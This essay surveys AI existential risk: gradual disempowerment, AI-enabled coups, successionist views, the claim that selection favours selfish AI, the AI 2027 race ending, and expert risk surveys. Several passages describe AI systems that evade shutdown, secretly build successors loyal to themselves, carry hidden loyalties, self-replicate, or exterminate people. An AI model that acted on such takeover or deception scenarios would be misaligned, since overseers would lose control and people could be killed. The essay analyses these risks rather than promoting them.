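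If B doesn't know how to do this, it has to spend time finding out. Greenblatt supposed that B starts anywhere between three months behind and three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and that a month's work gives it a 50% chance of success. B can afford the month only if it starts more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases. Its chance of winning with people still in control is therefore:

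1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

The delay makes B's chances three times worse. But Greenblatt wouldn't call this gradual disempowerment, because people lose control here by failing to make AI obedient. He thinks the work of making it obedient delays a company only once. If every new generation of AI needed another long delay, careful companies would keep falling behind, and the argument for gradual disempowerment would be much stronger.

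He also argued that keeping people alive would be cheap. Feeding everyone now takes around 1% of the world's economic output, and would take a smaller share of a larger economy. Another participant replied that food was a low standard, because supporting people as comfortably as they live today would take nearly everything the economy now produces.

Both figures can be right, because the share depends on when someone has to pay. If the economy grew tenfold, today's total output would equal a tenth of the new total. Binder thinks an automated economy might double every year, and at that rate it would grow tenfold in a little over three years.

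The other participant then asked how anyone who paid to support people could compete with those who didn't. Suppose one company spends $5,000 a month on a human worker and $5,000 on five AI workers, while a rival spends $10,000 on ten AI workers. The rival has ten workers to the other company's six, so investors choose the rival. A country that supported its population might lose to a ruthless neighbour in the same way.

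A rough calculation, which wasn't part of the exchange, suggests that much depends on how generous the country is. Suppose the neighbour reinvests all its output, and let *t* be the number of times its economy has doubled. Both start with an output of 1. If the generous country spends a fixed amount *u* on its people and reinvests the rest, its output becomes:

u + (1 − u) × 2ᵗ

If feeding everyone takes 1% of output at the start, the country's economy falls about 1% behind its neighbour's, and the gap never widens. If support takes half of output at the start, its economy ends up about half the size of its neighbour's.

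Now suppose the country gives its people a constant share *s* of a growing economy. Its output becomes:

2⁽¹⁻ˢ⁾ᵗ

A country that gives its people a 10% share has doubled nine times when its neighbour has doubled ten times, so it is half the size. After its neighbour's twentieth doubling, it is a quarter of the size. A country therefore falls much further behind its competitors by letting its people share in growth than by just keeping them alive. This calculation leaves out war, in which even a smaller gap might be decisive, and assumes that countries can't agree to share at the same rate.

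By the end of the exchange, Greenblatt was defending the narrower claim that if AI is obedient, at least a few people can stay in control, and they can cheaply keep everyone else alive. He didn't think the typical person should find this reassuring. The other participant accepted that people might live like this for decades but expected one to three people to hold the power, and wondered what would stop them from abusing it.

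### When a small group no longer needs soldiers

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a small group could come to power. Today, anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs many people to help, or at least not to resist. Soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, and coups often fail because enough of them do. AI systems that did this work without refusing would remove that obstacle.

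A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could secretly build loyalty to herself into systems that the army later buys. A company or government with sole access to the best AI could use it to plan a coup and develop weapons for it. None of these requires a misaligned AI, and in the head of state's case, the AI might be working exactly as its developers intended.

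The coup plans require armies to hand over a great deal of work to machines first. Other people could insist that military AI obey the law as well as its commander, or check it for hidden loyalties before using it. Having several companies with equally good AI could also stop any one of them from gaining a decisive lead. These precautions would have to be in place before the coup, because afterwards the people who wanted them could not rely on soldiers to refuse orders.

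A coup leader would also run a serious risk of losing power to the AI he used. A commenter on the report thought that seizing power this way would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take over instead, since the leader would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. If the AI took over a country and then handed it to him as promised, that would be some evidence that developers had learned to make AI obedient.

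### Whom human rulers would keep

A human ruler with obedient AI could apply the keep-or-replace rule and support only people whose work was worth more than their upkeep. For a while, the ruler would still need some workers. A ruler who had replaced soldiers with drones might still depend on electricians to repair power stations. But rulers also have friends, relatives, enemies and prejudices, and these could affect whom they support more than the value of anyone's work.

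| What the ruler selects by | Who is safest | Who is in most danger |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | People whose work machines can't yet do cheaply | People whose work is worth less than their upkeep |
| Ownership | Owners of land, energy, chips or AI | People who live on wages |
| Loyalty | Family, allies and trusted followers | Critics and anyone under suspicion |
| Fear of revolt | Groups worth buying off | Groups too weak to be worth buying off, or too dangerous to tolerate |
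| Enmity | The ruler's own people | The enemy's people, however skilled |

Oil states provide some evidence about which of these matters in practice. Kulveit and colleagues note that the governments of these states use oil money to keep the loyalty of important groups, such as the army and wealthy families. A general's loyalty is useful to a ruler mostly because the general could otherwise overthrow him. If machines replaced the army, the general might lose his privileges along with everyone else, while a relative of the ruler who did no work might keep hers.

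Of the ways to select who dies, targeting enemies could kill the most people. Many AI researchers think the main danger of nuclear war comes from nations or groups using AI to wipe out their adversaries, not from AI agents deciding to end humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such an attacker wouldn't spare the other side's engineers for their skills, and might kill them first because they could build weapons.

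Nearly all human rulers care about somebody, which probably gives them one advantage over an indifferent AI. In a rich automated economy, supporting the whole population would cost them so little that even mild compassion, or a wish to be admired, could be enough to make them do it. If they let people starve, it would be because they wanted to or weren't paying attention. But killing people would also be easy, and they wouldn't need help from anyone who could object. With one ruler, everyone's survival would depend on that person's character, and then on the successor's.

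### Disempowerment without death

The people at the top might not stay in charge either. If they left more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems made better decisions, they could lose control without a fight. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that the likely result of present AI development is that humanity survives comfortably but never regains control. He thinks this could happen whether AI systems seize power or people hand it to them.

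Nesov agrees that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people, but he finds this reassuring. Farm animals suffer because farmers benefit from them and treat their suffering as a side effect, and conquered peoples and lower classes have suffered for similar reasons. An AI that wanted nothing from people would have no reason to work them hard or keep them in bad conditions. If it cared about them slightly, it could give them a small amount of matter and energy and help them live on it as well as possible.

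Humanity would lose almost everything it might otherwise have had. Nesov counts about four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, and humanity would get a tiny fraction of them. This would limit how far people could develop, because a given amount of matter can support only so much computing. In the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, it would also limit how long they could last.

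A commenter objected that this outcome depends on a very precise amount of care, since AI systems would let people die out if they valued them slightly less and would share real power if they valued them slightly more. The range may be wider than that, because keeping people alive would take so few resources that many degrees of care would be enough for survival but not for a share of the galaxies. Nesov accepts that his argument fails if the AI systems don't care at all.

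He also accepts that the period before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage is dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that an impatient superintelligence might use up the living world before it had a convenient way to save people. Nesov replied that a stingy one could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data. It could use the internet as a record of human culture, and AI systems could play the parts of people until the first new generation grew up. He acknowledged that this would kill everyone now alive, but would still count it as preserving the future of humanity.

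## Replacement of humanity by AI successors

Nesov would count humanity's future as preserved even if an AI let everyone die and later bred new people from stored genes. Some thinkers go much further and would accept successors that aren't human at all. Replacement differs from plain extinction because something carries on some kind of civilisation in humanity's place, and because some people think this would be acceptable or even good.

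Humanity could be replaced in four ways. AI systems could kill people and take their place. They could outcompete people for work, land and energy, completing a gradual loss of human influence that could begin in states and firms. People could choose to have fewer and fewer children. Or they could change themselves, with implants, genetic engineering or uploading, until their descendants were no longer human.

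A voluntary decline in births would kill nobody. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would die out after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Any group that kept having children could stop the decline, so nearly everyone would have to make the same choice for centuries.

People could also change as a group. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) considers whether humans are entering a new evolutionary transition, and emphasizes transitions that produce a larger unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Something similar happened to the bacteria that became mitochondria, which now power human cells. Mitochondria survive because they are useful to the cell, but they can no longer live outside it.

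### People who welcome successors

The best-known image of this idea comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, produced by people's minds rather than their bodies. He expected the machines to work for people for a while and then go their own way, as children do, while humanity faded away.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), thinks that succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

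1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first reason may overstate how much agreement is needed to slow AI down. A few governments that controlled the supply of advanced chips might do it without agreeing on how to run the world. The fourth reason assumes that intelligence brings power, which Toby Walsh disputes. Sutton's conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because he counts "augmented humans" among the possible successors, and they might take over without anyone dying.

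Sutton regards the change as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AI systems are designed and could design others. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends meeting the change with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. He told Patel that people can choose whether to think of AI systems as their offspring or as strangers. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

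Patel accepted all four reasons but didn't find them comforting. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that the world's present state is "pretty bad". But people who have little influence can still be worse off if they lose it. Patel suggested raising AI as people raise children, by teaching it honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone shared. Patel thought not, but parents can teach a child not to lie without universal agreement on values.

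Sutton's position varies. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects the outcome to be an "unalloyed good", though several decades away. In conversation with Patel, he accepted that some successions could turn out badly and agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. If he means that strictly, he would have to reject succession by killing and probably most forms of displacement.

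Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly believes that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that the result will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. This is Max Tegmark's summary of Page's side of an argument with Elon Musk, from *Life 3.0*, as quoted in Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. According to Tegmark, Musk asked why Page was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and Page accused him of being "speciesist", meaning prejudiced against minds made of silicon. This is a second-hand account of a private argument, so it may not do justice to Page's reasons.

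Someone who would give a conscious AI no moral standing just because it isn't human can fairly be called speciesist. The charge is much weaker against someone who doesn't want to die, because treating humans and AI systems as equals requires counting human interests in full, including the interest in staying alive.

Other advocates approve of AI successors only under certain conditions. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, the podcaster Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton for a series on how people should define and create a "worthy successor". The phrase implies that some successors would be unworthy.

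It is unclear how many AI researchers would accept succession. Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) revised an earlier letter by four other writers into an open letter asking future AI systems to spare humanity. The letter says that the systems' makers might not mind human extinction, but that few people who have thought about the matter share this view. This claim is about people in general, and those who build AI could think differently.

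### Whether competition favours selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, shares Sutton's expectation that power could pass to AI, but finds it alarming. He argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection, which requires only three conditions:

- **Variation:** AI systems differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, modify or imitate them.
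- **Differential fitness:** some kinds of system spread more than others.

AI already meets these conditions, but so do web browsers, which aren't dangerous. Hendrycks therefore also has to argue that selection will usually favour selfish systems, and that it will outweigh developers' efforts to make AI safe. He calls a system "selfish" if it behaves in ways that help it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs, for example, helps spread its own genes without intending to.

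In his main example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies copy it. An AI that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off.

Hendrycks refers to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next and applies to anything that varies and leaves successors. A standard form is:

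Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is how many successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers changes in the trait between a system and its successors, such as those caused by retraining.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of AI systems will break the law when they can get away with it, and that each of these leaves 1.1 successors for every one left by a law-abiding system. Lawbreakers become the majority after 49 generations, or about four years if a new generation appears every month. But if developers find and correct more than about 9% of the lawbreaking successors in each generation, the lawbreakers' share shrinks. A small advantage is enough to spread a bad trait unless developers can see the trait and make fairly modest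 corrections.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas today's systems learn in ways that their makers don't fully understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition will make AIs selfish, because customers abandon products that cheat them, at least when they notice.

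In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development looks more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favor docile ones. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry adds that the other common argument that AI will seek power, which holds that almost any goal gives a system reasons to do so, relies on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are related.

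Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same distinction central to a warning in *Evolvable AI*, which contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. After Boudry criticised the paper, their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argued that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour and so may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

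Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), points out that breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He thinks current AI systems have no drives of their own, and that their apparent deception serves no interest of theirs, because their survival doesn't depend on whether it works. One reader objected that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 caused harm without needing malice or an ego. It seems right that an AI doesn't need evolved drives to be dangerous, but the break-in doesn't show that those agents had them.

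The two sides agree more about policy than about the present danger. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and Müller and colleagues want complete human control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. If AI escapes that control, Boudry sees one reason for hope in the fact that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations. But a parasite needs its host, so the comparison is reassuring only while AI still depends on people.

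### Objections to accepting a successor

Hendrycks thinks people who accept his prediction but welcome the result confuse evolution with progress. Evolution gave humans an appetite for sugar, which harms them when food is plentiful, and a tendency to favour their own kin, which feeds racism. Competition among AI systems might likewise produce successors that spread well but are bad at everything people hoped they would do. The competition might also be bad for the AI systems, if they lived in constant conflict.

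The successors might also not be conscious. A civilisation of machines could explore space and write symphonies while nobody in it felt anything, and on many views of ethics its success would then have little or no value. Chakrabarti's letter uses this possibility to argue for delay. If humans survive, they may eventually create conscious machines, so an AI whose goal is a universe full of conscious minds has a reason to keep humans at least until then.

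Waiting would lose very little even by the advocates' standards. Hendrycks estimates that a slower pace would lose at worst a few galaxies a year. If the loss were four a year, out of Nesov's four billion reachable galaxies, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of them. Waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a worthless successor by more than one in ten million.

Even if AI successors were conscious, happy and admirable, consent would still be a problem, because nobody has asked the eight billion people alive today whether they want to be replaced. Chakrabarti asks any AI that believes it shares human values to hold long discussions with a representative group of people before it acts. This would be a safeguard against mistakes, but the group couldn't consent to other people's deaths. Carlsmith allows that humanity might rightly choose to share power with AI, but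 that doesn't extend to some people making the choice for everyone else.

The value of AI successors wouldn't excuse killing the humans they replaced. Most people would reject the argument that a landlord may kill his tenants because the next family will be larger and happier. Someone who judges acts only by their total consequences might accept it if the gain were large enough, but they would also have to accept humans killing other humans on the same terms. Advocates of AI succession who dislike that conclusion need a way for it to happen without killing, through births, voluntary change or an agreement to share the world.

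### The race ending of *AI 2027*

AI 2027 (2025), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, includes a detailed story in which AI replaces people by killing them. In the "race" ending, one of two, an American company keeps using an AI that its safety researchers distrust. That AI secretly designs a successor to serve it instead of the company, and the successor later makes a deal with its Chinese rival to create a joint AI called Consensus-1.

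People are very useful to the AI for a short time. In 2028 it directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its robot factories, and it pays them spectacularly. By late 2029 only a few people still have anything to sell to the robot economy, such as old equipment for scrap, and the rest live on a generous basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that people are in its way, and it makes no exception for those who built its factories. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

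The AI's robots scan the victims' brains, and it stores the scans with human genomes. Later it also makes bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in imitation offices, read reports on the AI's achievements and approve of everything, which satisfies a drive the AI acquired earlier. They resemble the near-humans that Soares fears a slightly caring AI would keep. But the AI didn't select them from living people, because it was easier to make creatures that always approved than to keep people who might not.

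AI 2027 says in a note that, because of the brain scans, it arguably describes a future in which only a few people died. That would require someone to eventually run the scans, and the story mentions study as well as revival as a possible use for them. Another note says the writers are unsure whether the AI would be indifferent to people. It could quite plausibly care about them to some extent, which could change the ending.

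The plot also assumes that an AI's abilities come with lasting drives of its own. Boudry reports that Séb Krier, of Google, objected to the same assumption in a later, more hopeful scenario by the same group. The group replied that people inside AI companies describe their systems in terms of motives because doing so helps predict what the systems do.

### Uploading by choice

In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a much gentler route, in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain one layer at a time. The surgeon measures a layer, writes a program that imitates it, and lets the patient switch between the tissue and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until a computer does everything the brain did.

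If everyone on Earth chose to be replaced by AI successors, whether humanity had survived would depend on what has to continue for it to count as surviving. The same criteria give different answers for what remains of humanity in *AI 2027* and for people bred later from the genomes stored in that scenario.

| Case | Same biology? | Memories continue? | Did people consent? | Human values continue? |
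|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office creatures in *AI 2027* | Doubtful | No | No | Hardly, since they approve of everything |
| Stored brain scans | No | Only if someone runs them | No | Only if someone runs them |
| New people bred from stored genomes | Yes | No | No | Perhaps, depending on who raises them |
| Uploads of everyone who chose it | No | Yes, if the copies are accurate | Yes | At first |

Defining humans by biology gives the oddest results. Many biologists class dogs as a kind of wolf, so by the same standard the office creatures might count as human, while an upload who remembers her childhood and misses her mother would not. Memory fits most people's idea of personal survival better, but copying complicates it. If a scanner left the original brain unharmed, there would be two people with the same memories, and the one in the original body would not accept the other's survival as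 a reason to be killed. Moravec's gradual method avoids having two people at once, but that alone doesn't show that the original survives.

Keeping the same values matters more to a civilisation's survival than to any one person's. A society could keep human literature, friendship and curiosity after every person now alive had died, as human societies do every century. Consent shows whether people had a say, but it can't show that anyone survived, because someone can consent to uploading and be wrong about what will happen to her. Even if uploads had no experience, they might still report that the operation had succeeded.

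Consent also becomes less free as more people upload. An upload could run much faster than a brain and copy itself for each new job, so people who refused to upload might soon be unable to earn a living. That could push some of them into uploading against their wishes. If 1% of humanity still refused, about 80 million people would live alongside uploads that had little use for their work. Those people might be safer than they would be under an alien AI, because many uploads would remember being human and have relatives who had refused. But uploads that used all their resources to copy themselves would come to outnumber those that used some to support their families.

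## How likely researchers and forecasters think each outcome is

Most published probabilities combine several of these outcomes in one number. A researcher who answers "10%" may mean a 10% chance that everyone dies, or a 10% chance that everyone is alive but powerless, and the people who publish the answer usually can't tell which.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The best-known figures come from the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

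| Cause named in the question | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer. The means are much higher because a minority of researchers gave very large figures.

Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. No median was above 10%, so at most half of any group gave a higher answer. The 51.4% figure therefore can't be the share who answered "more than 10%", though reports sometimes describe the range that way, as Grace and colleagues do in one passage.

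Researchers who were asked about losing control of AI gave a higher median and mean probability than those who were asked the general question about AI advances ruining humanity. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap of about three points between the means is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. Naming a specific danger may have made it easier to imagine.

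The answers don't show how researchers divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment. Someone certain that AI would leave everyone alive could still have answered 50% because of the risk of disempowerment. Each answer is therefore an upper limit on that person's probability of extinction, and their actual estimate could be far lower.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a broader question. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5% and a mean of 9%, and 68.3% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The mean is well below those for the direct questions, although "extremely bad" is at least as broad a category. Respondents may have given the worst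 outcomes a lower probability because they also had to assign probabilities to good ones.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If answers cluster at round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median can change a lot without many people changing their minds, so the small rise in the mean probably better reflects how far opinion shifted.

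These answers were also nearly two years old when they appeared, and came before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% said a slower pace would make them most optimistic, and the same share chose a faster one. The questions were too different to show a trend, and neither measured how likely respondents thought any outcome was.

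### Forecasts that count deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and panels, has asked about extinction separately. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The figure excludes futures in which people survive but are disempowered, which may partly explain why it is lower than the AI Impacts medians.

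In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

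| Catastrophe happens by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk. That is true for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure is more than twelve times as high with rapid progress. In their written reasons, forecasters agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and push governments to act in time to prevent one this deadly.

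A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so such a catastrophe could leave more than seven billion alive. A sudden extinction would meet the definition, but so would a war, an engineered disease, or a ruler's decision to kill the people he couldn't use, if it killed that many. Permanent disempowerment without mass death wouldn't count, nor would a slow extinction in which deaths never reached the threshold within any five-year period.

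The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

A low threshold also explains the high estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in June 2026. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so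 a stock market crash that killed nobody could qualify.

### What people in the industry said in 2026

The estimates most readers saw in September 2026 came from individuals. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. His statement appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, but a summary above the article gives the deadline as "this decade", which moves it from about 2036 to 2030.

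Coxon said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) also reports a warning of extermination "within the decade". A claim that something could happen by a certain date is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

Others gave higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports both figures and notes that Irving set no deadline in the statement it cites.

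Irving's figure comes from a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10% in the same series and called it absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees aren't representative, because it found them through its own contacts, many work on safety, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

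Some warnings became more specific as they spread. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quotation contains no number and doesn't mention extinction. The difference between loss of control and extinction matters here because Christiano had earlier given only about even odds that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

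### The estimates by outcome

The table sets these figures beside two that appeared earlier, from Matthew Barnett and Andrew Critch.

| Outcome | Who gave the estimate | Probability | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Forecasting tournament reported by IDM | Near 3% | End of the century | None stated |
| Extinction | Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | About 2036 | None stated |
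| Extinction | Nanda, 2026 | At least 10% | None stated | None stated |
| Extinction | Irving, 2026 | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Extinction | Williams, 2026 | 70%, reportedly | About 2029 | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Extinction caused directly by misaligned AI | Barnett | About 5% | None stated | AI transforms the world this century |
| Extinction after people gradually cede control | Critch, 2024 | 50% | Mostly by about 2050 | None stated |
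| Extinction or equally severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5% or 10% | None, or 100 years | None stated |
| Extinction or equally severe disempowerment | AI researchers, December 2024 | Median 10% | None | None stated |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Expert panel, 2026 | Median 2% | 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Expert panel, 2026 | Median 10% | 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
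| A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, for example | 272 experts, 2025 | More than 10% for each of 18 risks | 2030 | Business as usual |

Several rows include a figure of 10%, but it means something different in most of them. Hubinger's is the probability that everyone dies within ten years. The expert panel's is the probability that at least a tenth of humanity dies within 75 years, assuming AI progresses rapidly. None of these people gave a separate probability for a future in which humanity survives but never regains power.

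### Who answers, and how the question is put

The choice of respondents can change the result more than years of progress in AI. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same question that AI Impacts used in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced since 2023. But the main cause of the difference is probably that people who choose to attend an event about extinction are already worried about it.

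The AI Impacts surveys have a milder version of this problem. About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. In the 2024 survey, about 760 people gave a probability of 10% or more, less than 4% of the 19,874 addresses invited. Low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. Those who didn't respond may well hold similar views, but nobody knows whether they do.

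The direction of the bias is unclear. Worried researchers may be more willing to answer, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

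Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. In the December 2024 survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2098. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is mostly a collection of tasks.

Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI in two ways. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million, and the much lower figures came after they saw example odds for other improbable events. AI researchers work with numbers more often and might be less easily swayed, but someone who rarely thinks about probabilities below 1% may write "5%" to mean "very unlikely".

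Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its extinction question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it used three versions of the question, each with a median of 5% or 10%, and that everyone who finished the survey also answered the broader question about extremely bad outcomes. This is a fair defence against the charge that the result came from one choice of wording, but all three versions treat extinction and disempowerment as a single event, so their medians don't separate the two.

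### The missing record of past cases

Forecasters have no base rate (the frequency of an event in similar past cases) for what happens after someone builds a superintelligence, because there are no known past cases. They therefore have to choose a comparison. Someone who compares AI to earlier machines will start with an estimate of the risk near zero, while someone who compares humans to species that met a more capable competitor may start much higher.

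Expertise in AI doesn't fill this gap. Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, the AI researchers they surveyed have no special skill at forecasting, and that experts in other fields have often predicted badly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that no expert can have a track record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Superforecasters have a forecasting track record, but mostly on questions whose answers became known within a few years.

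The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that in the December 2024 survey a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, while another quarter put it at 25% or more. He takes this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything and that a layperson has no consensus to trust. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, reducing the chance by several orders of magnitude. The reader seems right that both chances justify precautions, but how much to give up for them may still depend on the size of the risk. A country might accept a ten-year delay in new medicines to avoid a 17% risk but refuse it for a far smaller one.

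### From a conditional figure to an overall one

A conditional probability says how likely something is if something else happens first. Quoting it without the condition can exaggerate a risk considerably. The expert panel's 10% for rapid progress is an example, because an overall figure also has to allow for slower progress. Let D be the catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Then:

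P(D) = P(slow) × P(D | slow) + P(middle) × P(D | middle) + P(rapid) × P(D | rapid)

*Introducing LEAP*, a post about the same panel, gives the average expert's chances of slow and rapid progress by 2030 as 28% and 23%, which leaves 49% for something in between. A reader disputed whether the experts' answers really meant this, so the weights serve here only as an illustration. The published results give no figure for D with middling progress. If it lies somewhere between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, the overall figure lies between these two:

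(0.28 × 2%) + (0.49 × 2%) + (0.23 × 10%) ≈ 3.8%

(0.28 × 2%) + (0.49 × 10%) + (0.23 × 10%) ≈ 7.8%

Quoting the 10% alone would therefore overstate the overall risk by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. If rapid progress were twice as likely, and the middle case correspondingly less likely, the lower estimate of the overall risk would rise to about 5.7% and the higher estimate would stay the same. The calculation is rough because it mixes medians with averages, and the result may not match any single expert's view.

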